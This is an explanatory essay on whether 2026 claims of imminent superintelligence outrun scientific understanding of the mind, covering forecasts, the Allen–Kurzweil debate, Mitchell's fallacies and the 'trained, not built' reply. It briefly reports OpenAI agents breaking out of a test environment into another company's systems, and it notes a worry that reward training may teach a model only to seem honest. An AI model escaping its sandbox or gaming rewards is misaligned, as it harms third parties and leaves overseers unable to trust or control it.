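# Whether claims of imminent superintelligence outrun scientific understanding of mind and matter

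## What is being claimed, and what critics say it assumes

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea for decades, mostly as a distant prospect. By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were describing it as near or already present, and some forecasters predicted it would arrive within a year or two. Critics reply that these people claim more than anyone knows. They argue that science has no accepted account of how a brain produces a mind, and that intelligence does not by itself cure a disease or build a power station. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about how much a person has to understand before making a forecast.

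### The claims of 2026

On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on X that "Superintelligence is arriving". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he argues that the remaining obstacle to AI models greatly surpassing humanity in every field is "no longer intelligence" but specialist know-how, "plumbing and experimentation".

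Wang was responding to a mathematical result. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of code rather than a paper. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check an argument step by step. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative ran their own checks and expressed confidence in the proof, but nobody had yet produced an explanation that a mathematician could read. *AI #196*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines. Wang credited the result to an "alien mind that we don't understand". Mint's *Elon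 Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* quotes that phrase alongside Elon Musk's announcement, on the same day, that superintelligence was already here. Wang's phrase bears closely on the dispute because he treats the proof as evidence of where AI is going while granting that people do not understand what produced it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made a bolder-sounding statement on a podcast in July: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). How much he was claiming depends on what "singularity" means. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* defines it as the point where AI overtakes human intelligence and then improves too fast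 for people to predict or control. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) defines it by accelerating progress alone, and cautions that Altman had not confirmed the arrival of human-level AI. On that looser definition, he could be right even if no superintelligent machine exists. He seems to have meant something like it, since he spoke of an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. The scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, complained that none of the executives who talk this way has defined what they mean, in remarks that The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collects with those of other sceptics.

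The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, does define its terms. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, provided that developers do not deliberately slow down by much. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028, meaning AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and so able to automate all white-collar work. This second milestone is closer to the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, because a Superhuman AI Researcher need only master one occupation.

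This was a sudden change of mind. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that its authors' dates had barely moved, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The main cause of the change was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that the company's models' test scores were climbing at nearly twice the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check all of this, because the public version of the report omits the specific evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Lifland and his co-authors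 also warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### The slow forecasts, and what each one dates

The best-known slow forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050. The panel defines this as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The 2050 date is conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and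 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median estimate of that chance as 80%. Without the condition, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50% would be later than 2050.

Definitions do not explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts at virtually everything, which is a higher bar for skill than the panel's, yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds before 2028. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, months before METR's report, though its members had expected slower progress than company leaders all along. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings. The median expert in that paper gave a 60% chance that AI would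 solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem such as the Riemann hypothesis by 2040. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that forecasts of the past 18 months generally leaned towards slow progress too.

In other forecasts, the definition, or even the wording of the question, moves the date by decades. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, asked published AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 2042. When the question was when machines could take over every occupation, their answer was 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and AI Impacts says it does not know why they are 56 years apart, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article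 on a Hungarian business site. Some forecasters give no definition. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, for example, ends its list of predictions with just "AGI 2027", and Lee asks how anyone could score that a year later.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. An AGI could, for example, draft a contract in the morning and learn an unfamiliar accounting program in the afternoon, each about as well as a competent employee. It would also need to handle many other kinds of work. Definitions differ, and the panel's is strict. Present systems fall short in areas such as learning on the job. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

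A superintelligence would have to outdo the best human experts in nearly every intellectual pursuit, from chemistry to legal argument. A chess program that beats every human player is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for when superintelligence has arrived. People also use the word loosely; thezvi, for example, applies it even to a system that can only automate AI research.

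Engineers make these systems by training them. They start with a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They give it, for example, a sentence with the last word missing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that the right word becomes slightly more probable. The procedure repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to complete a sentence; they are contained somewhere in the numbers. Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2, and the two had much the same design.

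Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. For example, a model might devise and test a better training method, then use it to produce a successor, which would do the same. Outlook India notes that AI systems already write code and run experiments for their developers, but none has yet developed a successor on its own. The Superhuman AI Researcher matters so much to the AI Futures Project because it would make this cycle possible.

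### Four charges that critics often run together

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argue that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They add that fluent text tempts people to imagine a mind behind it. These objections appear together in The Week and are easy to mistake for one, but the first is about measurement and the second is about minds, and a person can accept either without the other. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, similarly dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI together as "made up". Critics combine at least four separate charges in this way.

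One charge is that building a mind requires a scientific account of how minds work. The argument is that an engineer must know what a plan has to contain, and nobody knows this for a mind, so nobody can say how much work is left or when it will end. If that is right, it counts against every forecast above, fast or slow. The forecasters do not offer such an account. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from measures such as test scores, the speed-up that programmers report from AI, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. The human brain enters only in an older method. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this method, which uses the brain to estimate how much computation AGI would take and predicts AGI for the year when developers will have that much. This requires a figure for the brain's computing power, but no account of how it thinks. Whether the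 charge is right therefore depends on whether making an AI system requires a plan.

A critic could drop that charge and still hold that progress cannot be measured without a theory. On this view, AI systems are clearly getting better at tests, but no one can say how far a given score is from general intelligence, because no one knows what general intelligence consists of. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the trait its makers say it measures. Wang's argument is open to this objection. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang reasons from an OpenAI model's mastery of a hard school mathematics competition in December 2024 to the Riemann hypothesis, and concludes that raw intelligence was never the real bottleneck. That conclusion follows only if mathematics is a good gauge of general intelligence. The forecasters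 concede part of the point. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how long a task an AI system must be able to complete before it could replace human programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Their definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher avoids some of the difficulty because it refers to a company's choice of staff rather than to a trait. An observer could recognise that milestone without any theory, but predicting its date still requires some kind of scale for measuring progress.

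Critics also object that the mind may not be computation, or may not be only physical. These doubts are separate, because a person can believe that minds are wholly physical and still think that they depend on living tissue in a way that no program reproduces. Another may reject physicalism, the view that everything, minds included, is physical. Either doubt can take a strong form (machines can never do what minds do) or a weak one (nobody knows whether they can). But the forecasters' definitions refer to work and its cost, not to experience, so someone who believes in an immaterial soul could consistently expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027. To challenge the forecasters' dates on these grounds, a critic has to show that the work itself needs whatever the machine lacks.

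The last charge is that intelligence does not by itself give power over matter, since even a superb chemist has to wait for a reaction. Wang partly concedes this when he lists experimentation among the remaining gaps, but he treats it as the smaller part of the problem, not the larger part as the critics do. The charge has little bearing on the predicted dates, because the panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and the AI Futures Project refers to white-collar jobs. It applies instead to what enthusiasts expect to follow, which in Common Dreams' summary includes cures for diseases and an end to scarcity. A strict materialist who had no objections about tests or theories could make this charge without the other three.

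Forecasters have two general replies. The first is that engineers train AI systems rather than design them, so measured progress can continue without a theory of the mind. The second is that not understanding the mind is no reason to be confident that superintelligence is far off.

### A charge about knowledge

Apart from the strong form of the doubt about computation, none of these charges requires superintelligence to be impossible. They concern what anyone is in a position to know. AI might surpass humanity in 2027, and Wang might still have had too little evidence in November 2026 to know that it would. A critic who wins this argument has shown that the person announcing superintelligence lacked good grounds, but not that superintelligence is distant.

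The criticism applies most strongly to the most confident claims. Musk's announcement is unhedged. Lifland and colleagues attach odds and a condition, and an earlier AI Futures Project post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, described the group as "highly uncertain" about when AGI and superintelligence would come. Odds of 35–65% take less knowledge to justify than certainty does, but the forecaster still needs a reason for saying 50% rather than 5%. Confident denials need justification too. Marcus says that the singularity will not happen this decade, and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quotes, sees "no risk superintelligence is coming". If nobody understands minds well enough to promise superintelligence by 2028, Marcus and Prescod-Weinstein need some other reason to rule it out.

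## The case that building a mind requires understanding one

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay published in *Technology Review* in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that human-level AI would take a very long time because somebody would first have to work out how people think. They did not argue that it is impossible, as some mathematicians and philosophers do. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected machines to outrun human intelligence by about 2045. Kurzweil relied on his Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that information technologies become cheaper and more powerful at an exponential rate. Allen and Greaves objected that this is only a claim that past rates of progress predict future ones, and that such laws "will work until they don't" (quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

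### Allen and Greaves's argument

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the essay down into premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast enough hardware.
2. To get that software, people must work out in detail how the brain functions, find a way to copy brains, or build an equivalent from scratch.
3. Brain science will probably not get that far by 2045.
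4. Copying brains is unlikely by 2045, because the copyist would need to know how the parts behave.
5. Creating an equivalent from scratch is unlikely by 2045, because AI research is far from that goal and shows no sign of exponential improvement.
6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

Few people would dispute the point about software, since a spreadsheet program that runs a million times faster is still a spreadsheet program. The list of routes is also hard to add to, because "from scratch" covers any approach that neither copies a brain nor follows from brain science.

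The step to the conclusion is not secure, because at least one of several routes can be likely to succeed even when each is unlikely to. If each of the three had a 30% chance of success by 2045, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Allen and Greaves can avoid this result only if the routes tend to fail together, and they did think that one obstacle blocks all three.

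They called that obstacle the complexity brake. They argued that scientists who go deeper into a natural system need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it, and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. Their main example was the brain, where closer study reveals more variation among neurons. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their line that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Kurzweil expects each advance to speed up the next, but if the brake exists, each advance also adds to what has to be explained, so a field that doubles its output of findings may be no nearer a full explanation.

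Breakthroughs in brain science also come at irregular intervals. *Existential risk from AI*, an online argument map, quotes Allen and Greaves on the "unpredictable flashes of insight" that interrupt slow laboratory work. Their examples include the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons, and of neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. Kurzweil's timetable would require such discoveries to come faster and faster.

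The weakness of the complexity brake argument, as AI Impacts points out, is that Allen and Greaves described progress only in qualitative terms, and it is hard to get from "slow, with far to go" to "not by 2045". People with at least as much expertise disagreed with them about the pace of both brain science and AI.

They compared copying a brain to simulating a bird in flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not get a programmer far, they wrote, because "we also need to know how everything functions together" (quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*). A scan might likewise record every neuron and connection in a brain but not what each neuron does when a signal reaches it, and nobody could make the copy run without knowing that.

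Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied the same month that people can already model systems they do not understand. He argued that scanners are improving exponentially and saw no reason why they should capture only the brain's anatomy and not its activity. That may be right in principle, but he expected working models of human brains "sometime this century", which could still mean none by 2045.

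The bird analogy can also support the other side. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a character called Longs lists important differences between birds and flying machines, such as that birds flap while the machines use propellers and fixed wings. The list works as parody because aeroplanes fly despite these differences. An engineer has to know a great deal about birds to reproduce one, but not to carry passengers through the air. This suggests that someone might build an equivalent of a brain from scratch while knowing little about brains, though it doesn't make copying a brain any easier.

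### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his book. He mainly disputed the premise that a scientific understanding of the brain is far off. He took Allen to be saying that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique, and argued that the genome is too small for this to be true. He estimated that the brain's design takes up only tens of millions of bytes in the genome, whereas a design with no repeated circuits would need hundreds of trillions. Since the brain has about 100 trillion connections, its circuits must repeat on a massive scale. Kurzweil thought that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms. On this view, scientists need to understand each type of neuron and how the repeated modules connect, which is far less work than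 understanding every circuit separately.

The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's design has to be, but not how hard that description is to find or interpret. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have spent centuries working out what follows from them. The complexity brake is a claim about effort, so a calculation of the genome's size does not refute it. Kurzweil granted that the translation of a genome into a brain "is not straightforward", and that experience adds a significant amount of information afterwards, though he said the same of AI systems.

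Kurzweil also defended his law by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas particle, he wrote, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. He believed that individual technology projects are similarly unpredictable while the overall trend is steady. When one technique reaches its limit, as the shrinking of vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, researchers come under pressure to find another. These are reasons to expect cheaper computing, but they do little to answer the complaint that computing is not enough.

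His most damaging remark is about why he wanted to study the brain. He hoped to find methods that would speed up AI research, "much of which has progressed without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. If that is true, building a mind from scratch may not depend on brain science at all. Kurzweil did not develop the point in his reply, and the AI of 2011 gave the point little support. According to Big Think, Allen had dismissed the field's advances as "narrow, rigid, and brittle".

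### Mitchell's four fallacies

Ten years later AI systems were much better, but Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought people were misjudging what the improvement meant. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she asks why predictions about AI so often fail. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Several car companies promised self-driving cars for 2020. Such optimism attracts funding, which dries up when progress stalls, a slump researchers call an "AI winter". Mitchell attributes the cycle partly to a poor understanding of what intelligence is and describes four fallacies that result.

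People commit the first when they treat narrow intelligence as lying on a continuum with general intelligence, and so assume that one remarkable feat by a machine brings the whole field closer to a general mind. Commentators hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and later called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

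Another mistake is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the board game Go, which their program AlphaGo had mastered, as one of "the most challenging of domains". Gary Marcus replied that charades, which children play, would be much harder for a machine, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Mitchell takes her explanation from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that perception and movement evolved over a billion years and that people do not notice how much work they involve. Lists of tasks that are hard for machines can date quickly, however. Mitchell's includes carrying on a conversation, which chatbots were doing fluently within two years.

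Mitchell's third fallacy is the "wishful mnemonic", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs proving. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When a program beat the human score on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But programs can do well on many of these tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts, without having the skill the test is named after.

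Finally, she challenges the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites a 2020 report's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough for a machine to match the brain's performance, given the right software. She comments, "No body needed!" She counters with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body. For example, the brain structures involved in thought have many links to those that control sensing and movement, and many abstract concepts seem to rest on physical ones. She also doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence of the kind Nick Bostrom imagines, which is brilliant at turning the Earth's resources into paperclips but has no common sense. In her view, nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can exist apart from emotions and culture.

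That evidence about human beings supports the view that their intelligence depends on a body, but a machine might do the same work by other means. The rest of Mitchell's paper is mainly about how people judge progress, and a reader could accept it and still think that AGI might arrive unexpectedly soon. Mitchell wrote that researchers still disagreed about whether deep learning, the method behind current systems, needed only more data and more layers of artificial neurons, or whether something more fundamental was missing. She did not claim to know that deep learning would fail.

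Mitchell ends by comparing AI with alchemy, as several researchers had before her. Terry Winograd wrote in 1977 that he and his colleagues in AI were pouring together different combinations of substances to see what happened, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research said much the same four decades later. Mitchell concludes that the field needs a scientific understanding of intelligence. Winograd's comparison also supports the other side, because he wrote that the alchemists' practical experience provided the data from which a theory of chemistry could develop, so practice came before theory. But the alchemists never turned lead into gold by their methods, and without a theory they could not tell that they were no closer to it after centuries of work. People who experiment without a theory can make real discoveries, but they are in a poor position to say how close they are to a particular one.

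### The claim that AGI is limited by theory

Marcus A. Thomas (2025) takes a firmer position on what Mitchell left open, arguing in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that a lack of theory is holding back AGI and that more data or larger models will not make up for it. He builds on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who hold that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then look for errors in them. Thomas accordingly defines AGI as a non-biological system "capable of the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge", without mentioning whether it can do a job as well as a person. Explanatory knowledge accounts for what people observe by proposing mechanisms they cannot observe.

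He begins with a pocket calculator. It contains knowledge, since it gets sums right, but it has a fixed set of procedures and cannot learn from a mistake. Thomas thinks that a language model is similar in one respect. Before training starts, engineers choose the model's architecture, its vocabulary and the greatest length of text it can take in. These choices fix a family of possible models, which he writes as:

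H = { p_θ : θ ∈ Θ }

Here θ is one setting of the model's parameters, Θ is the set of all possible settings, and p_θ is the model with setting θ, which gives a probability to each possible next word. Training changes θ, which selects a different member of this family of models but never enlarges the family. If the right explanation lies outside the family, more data will not help. Thomas calls the resulting mistakes unreachable errors.

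Thomas also argues that observation alone does not reveal causes. Suppose a model has processed years of barometer readings and weather reports. It can estimate P(storm | low reading), the probability of a storm when the barometer is low. But the records alone do not give it P(storm | do(low reading)), the probability of a storm if somebody opens the barometer and pushes the needle down. The same correlation could arise if barometers caused storms, if storms caused low readings, or if falling air pressure caused both. This is a standard result from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Thomas concludes that a model could fit everything in its data and still go wrong when it acts.

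According to Thomas, research on general intelligence has to answer three questions. How do a system's errors, including those it has not yet noticed, change as it acts? Which errors can it never reach with a fixed set of hypotheses? And how do guessing and criticism enlarge that set? Thomas proposes some principles to guide the work but does not claim to have a full theory, which he says might also explain how general intelligence relates to consciousness.

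Pearl's result is a theorem, but it applies to purely observational data without added assumptions about causes. Much of the training text describes experiments, in which somebody intervened, and an AI agent that runs code can see the effects of its own actions. The argument about the fixed family is weaker still. A family with hundreds of billions of adjustable parameters may contain a great many explanations, so its boundary matters only if something that AGI needs lies outside it. Thomas also accepts that engineers enlarge the family when they give a model an external memory or let it handle longer texts, but he answers that the enlargement then comes from the engineers and not from the system's own knowledge.

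Thomas's definitions are compatible with some forecasts of rapid AI progress. He says that many modern AI systems have high competence but low intelligence, and an employer who wants an accountant is paying for competence. His definitions conflict more with forecasts about research, where the job is to produce new explanations. The Riemann proof complicates every side's argument, because it appears to settle a famous problem but doesn't yet give mathematicians a readable explanation.

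### How much of the brain scientists can explain

Allen and Greaves's argument was partly a prediction about brain science, and some of it can be checked fifteen years later. In August 2026 the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed the plans that leading researchers had set out in *The Future of the Brain*, a book of essays from November 2014. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) finds that the plans for collecting data have largely succeeded. The Allen Institute for Brain Science, which Paul Allen founded, planned to catalogue neurons by their genes, shape and electrical properties, map the connections between cell types, and record how neurons in sensory areas respond to different stimuli. The results are now free to download, and researchers have an atlas of the cell types in the mouse brain. They also have better tools, including a technique that combines DNA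 barcodes with physical expansion of brain tissue to help trace tightly packed neurons.

The attempt to simulate whole brains went badly. The Human Brain Project had about a billion euros and ten years, and its most prominent aim was to build large-scale simulations of rodent and human brains. In 2009 Henry Markram, who later led it, told a TED audience that if his earlier project succeeded, he would send them a hologram of an emulated brain in ten years. He lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building data infrastructure. Reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration found its results solid, but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

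Mineault blames poor management and also criticises the decision to simulate details that nobody had measured or, in many cases, had the tools to measure. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini had warned in the 2014 book that putting such details into a vast circuit was unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes. His warning resembles Allen and Greaves's point about the bird, and the project's record supports both.

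Explanations and treatments have lagged behind the data. In a review, Amy Ione saw "the dearth of an overarching theory" in the 2014 book (Ione (2017), in *Book Review by Amy Ione*), and Mineault reports that turning neuroscience into treatments is still hard. In *Elusive Cures*, Rust credits her fellow brain researchers with tremendous progress in collecting facts over three decades and examines why those facts have not yet solved brain disorders.

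The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986, but the diagram was not enough to tell them how signals travel through the worm's nervous system. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the activity of the others. The signals did not spread as models based on the diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through the mapped connections.

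Allen and Greaves's view of brain science has held up fairly well. Researchers know far more than they did in 2011, but they have gathered facts faster than they have explained them. This doesn't prove the complexity brake, because nobody can measure how much of a brain scientists understand, and even the meaning of "understand" is unsettled. Jain and Lichtman (2026), reviewing two decades of progress in mapping nervous systems down to individual synapses, call for a new definition of "understanding" the brain. They expect AI to help produce both that definition and predictive models of neural circuits. If they are right, brain science will depend on advances in AI, whereas Allen and Greaves thought that advances in AI would have to wait for brain science.

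### The premise that carries the argument

Slow progress in neuroscience delays AI only if engineers need neuroscience, or something like it, to build an equivalent of a brain from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought they did. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as writing, "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". The argument that all the routes fail together depends on this claim. Without it, building from scratch has its own odds of success, which can't be estimated from facts about neurons.

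They gave two reasons for it. The first was the poor state of AI in 2011, which could not show what later methods would achieve. The second was that the complexity brake also slows AI research. But they had described the brake as slowing scientists who try to understand natural systems. A computer program is not a natural system, and its builders need it to work, which may require much less than understanding it. The brake applies to them only if they must understand a mind before they can build one, which is the point in dispute.

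A defender can drop the claims about neuroscience and still argue that designing a mind will require some general theory of intelligence, even one not based on the brain, just as aeroplane designers could ignore feathers but not lift. Thomas makes an argument of this kind. It is better than the original because it does not depend on how much brain science has explained. It still depends on the assumption that engineers cannot produce an ability they would not know how to specify. If they can, human-level AI could arrive long before anyone understands how people think, even if everything Allen and Greaves wrote about the brain is true.

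## The reply that AI systems are trained, not designed

Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, suggested to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that forecasts like his assume consciousness will emerge in machines without anyone working out how. Kokotajlo replied "Totally" and said that AI systems "are trained; they're not built", so nobody has to understand how they work for them to work. If he is right, Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that creating the software for a mind first requires a science of cognition.

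The reply is weaker for consciousness, the subject of the conversation, than for intelligence. Training improves whatever the trainers can score, and nobody knows how to score consciousness. Kokotajlo claimed only that if consciousness is the ability to reflect on how one might be wrong, training on hard tasks will produce it, because the tasks require that ability. Work is much easier to score, and the forecasters define their milestones in terms of it.

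### What training does

A model with a single parameter, or weight, w, is enough to show the principle. The model takes in a number x and returns wx, and its trainers want it to return 2 when x is 1. The weight starts at 0, so the model returns 0. The trainers measure the error as the square of the difference, (w − 2)², which starts at 4.

The training procedure then works out the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error changes as w changes. Here the slope is 2(w − 2), or −4 at the start. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the error, so the procedure raises it. How far it goes depends on a step size that the trainers choose, in this case 0.1:

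new w = w − 0.1 × 2(w − 2)

The weight moves from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.72 and 0.976, while the error falls from 4 to 2.56, 1.64 and 1.05. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2, so after 20 steps the weight is about 1.98. An engineer could have set this weight to 2 directly, but the procedure is useful when nobody knows the right value.

A large language model has billions of weights, and its error depends on the probability it gave the word that actually came next in a text. A method called backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight in one backward pass through the model, and the training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly. Each weight's effect depends on the values of the others, so a single weight rarely means anything alone. In the small model, a weight of 2 clearly doubles the input, but an engineer can print out every number in a language model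 and still not know how it writes a letter of complaint. Kokotajlo told Douthat that there probably isn't even "a goal slot" inside. He thinks any goals such a system has come from circuitry that grew in response to training.

### What people still design

People still design much of an AI system. Suppose trainers want the small model to learn squaring from two examples, in which 1 should give 1 and 2 should give 4. With the form wx, the best weight is 1.8, which gives 1.8 and 3.6, so the total squared error cannot fall below 0.8 however long training continues. If someone changes the form to wx², a weight of 1 fits both examples perfectly. Engineers choose both this form, which is called the model's architecture, and the step size. In the doubling example, a step size of 1.1 would move the weight from 0 to 4.4, then to −0.88 and 5.46, further from the target each time.

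Developers also select the data, which limits what a model can learn. A model trained only on eighteenth-century letters will not learn to program in Python. Developers set the objective too, such as predicting the next word. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kokotajlo worries about the gap between what companies reward and what they want, because a model that earns high scores for seeming honest may learn only to seem honest.

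"Trained, not built" is an overstatement, because people build the training setup, although training produces the procedure that the finished model follows. But choosing an architecture takes judgement and a great deal of computing power, not a theory of the mind. Engineers can train a model with each of two architectures and keep whichever scores better, without having to specify how to think.

This leaves critics with a narrower objection, that training requires a way to score a system's work and some work is hard to score. Lean can check a proof, but nobody can quickly check whether a line of research deserves the next ten years. If superintelligence depends on that kind of judgement, trainers may need to understand better what good judgement consists of before they can reward it. Alternatively, they could wait for the results of the research, or reward easier tasks and test by experiment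 whether the ability carries over.

### The precedent of evolution

People who defend the reply often point out that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding or plan. Natural selection, working through variation and survival, produced an animal that can do algebra, so a designer with a theory of intelligence is evidently not necessary.

Engineers have some advantages over evolution. Selection favoured intelligence only where it helped animals leave descendants, whereas trainers can reward it directly. Mutations are random, but the training procedure uses the slope of the error to work out which way to move each weight. Language models also learn from text that intelligent beings have already written.

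Evolution, though, had more than three billion years, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to reproduce what selection did in that time. It is also hard to infer from this single success how easily intelligence evolves, because any creature that asks the question must live on a planet where it did. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion, that planet's inhabitants would find it in their own history. Evolution shows that intelligence can be produced without anyone understanding it, but gives almost no indication of how hard that is, let alone whether engineers will do it by 2027.

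### Technologies that came before their theories

Human inventors offer closer comparisons. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen installed a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley in England. His engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which scientists had demonstrated in the previous century, but he had no theory of heat. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how heat produces work in 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. In the meantime engineers greatly improved the steam engine. John Smeaton, for example, built a test engine, varied its parts and conditions one at a time, and measured the effect. Training improves an AI model in a similar way, though it adjusts billions of parameters at once.

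Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, had even less theory to work from. He discovered that food would keep for months if he sealed it in glass bottles and heated them in boiling water, and the French government paid him 12,000 francs for the method in 1810. He did not know that the heat was killing microbes, and it was about half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes make food spoil.

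Understanding sometimes comes after the technology, but Mitchell's alchemists failed without it, and some technologies needed the theory first. Natural uranium will not explode in any quantity, because less than 1% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a fairly small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode, which gave governments a reason to build enormous plants to separate it. An inventor would never have found this out by gradually improving bombs made of natural uranium, because none of them would have exploded. The theory was good enough that the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested a complete one.

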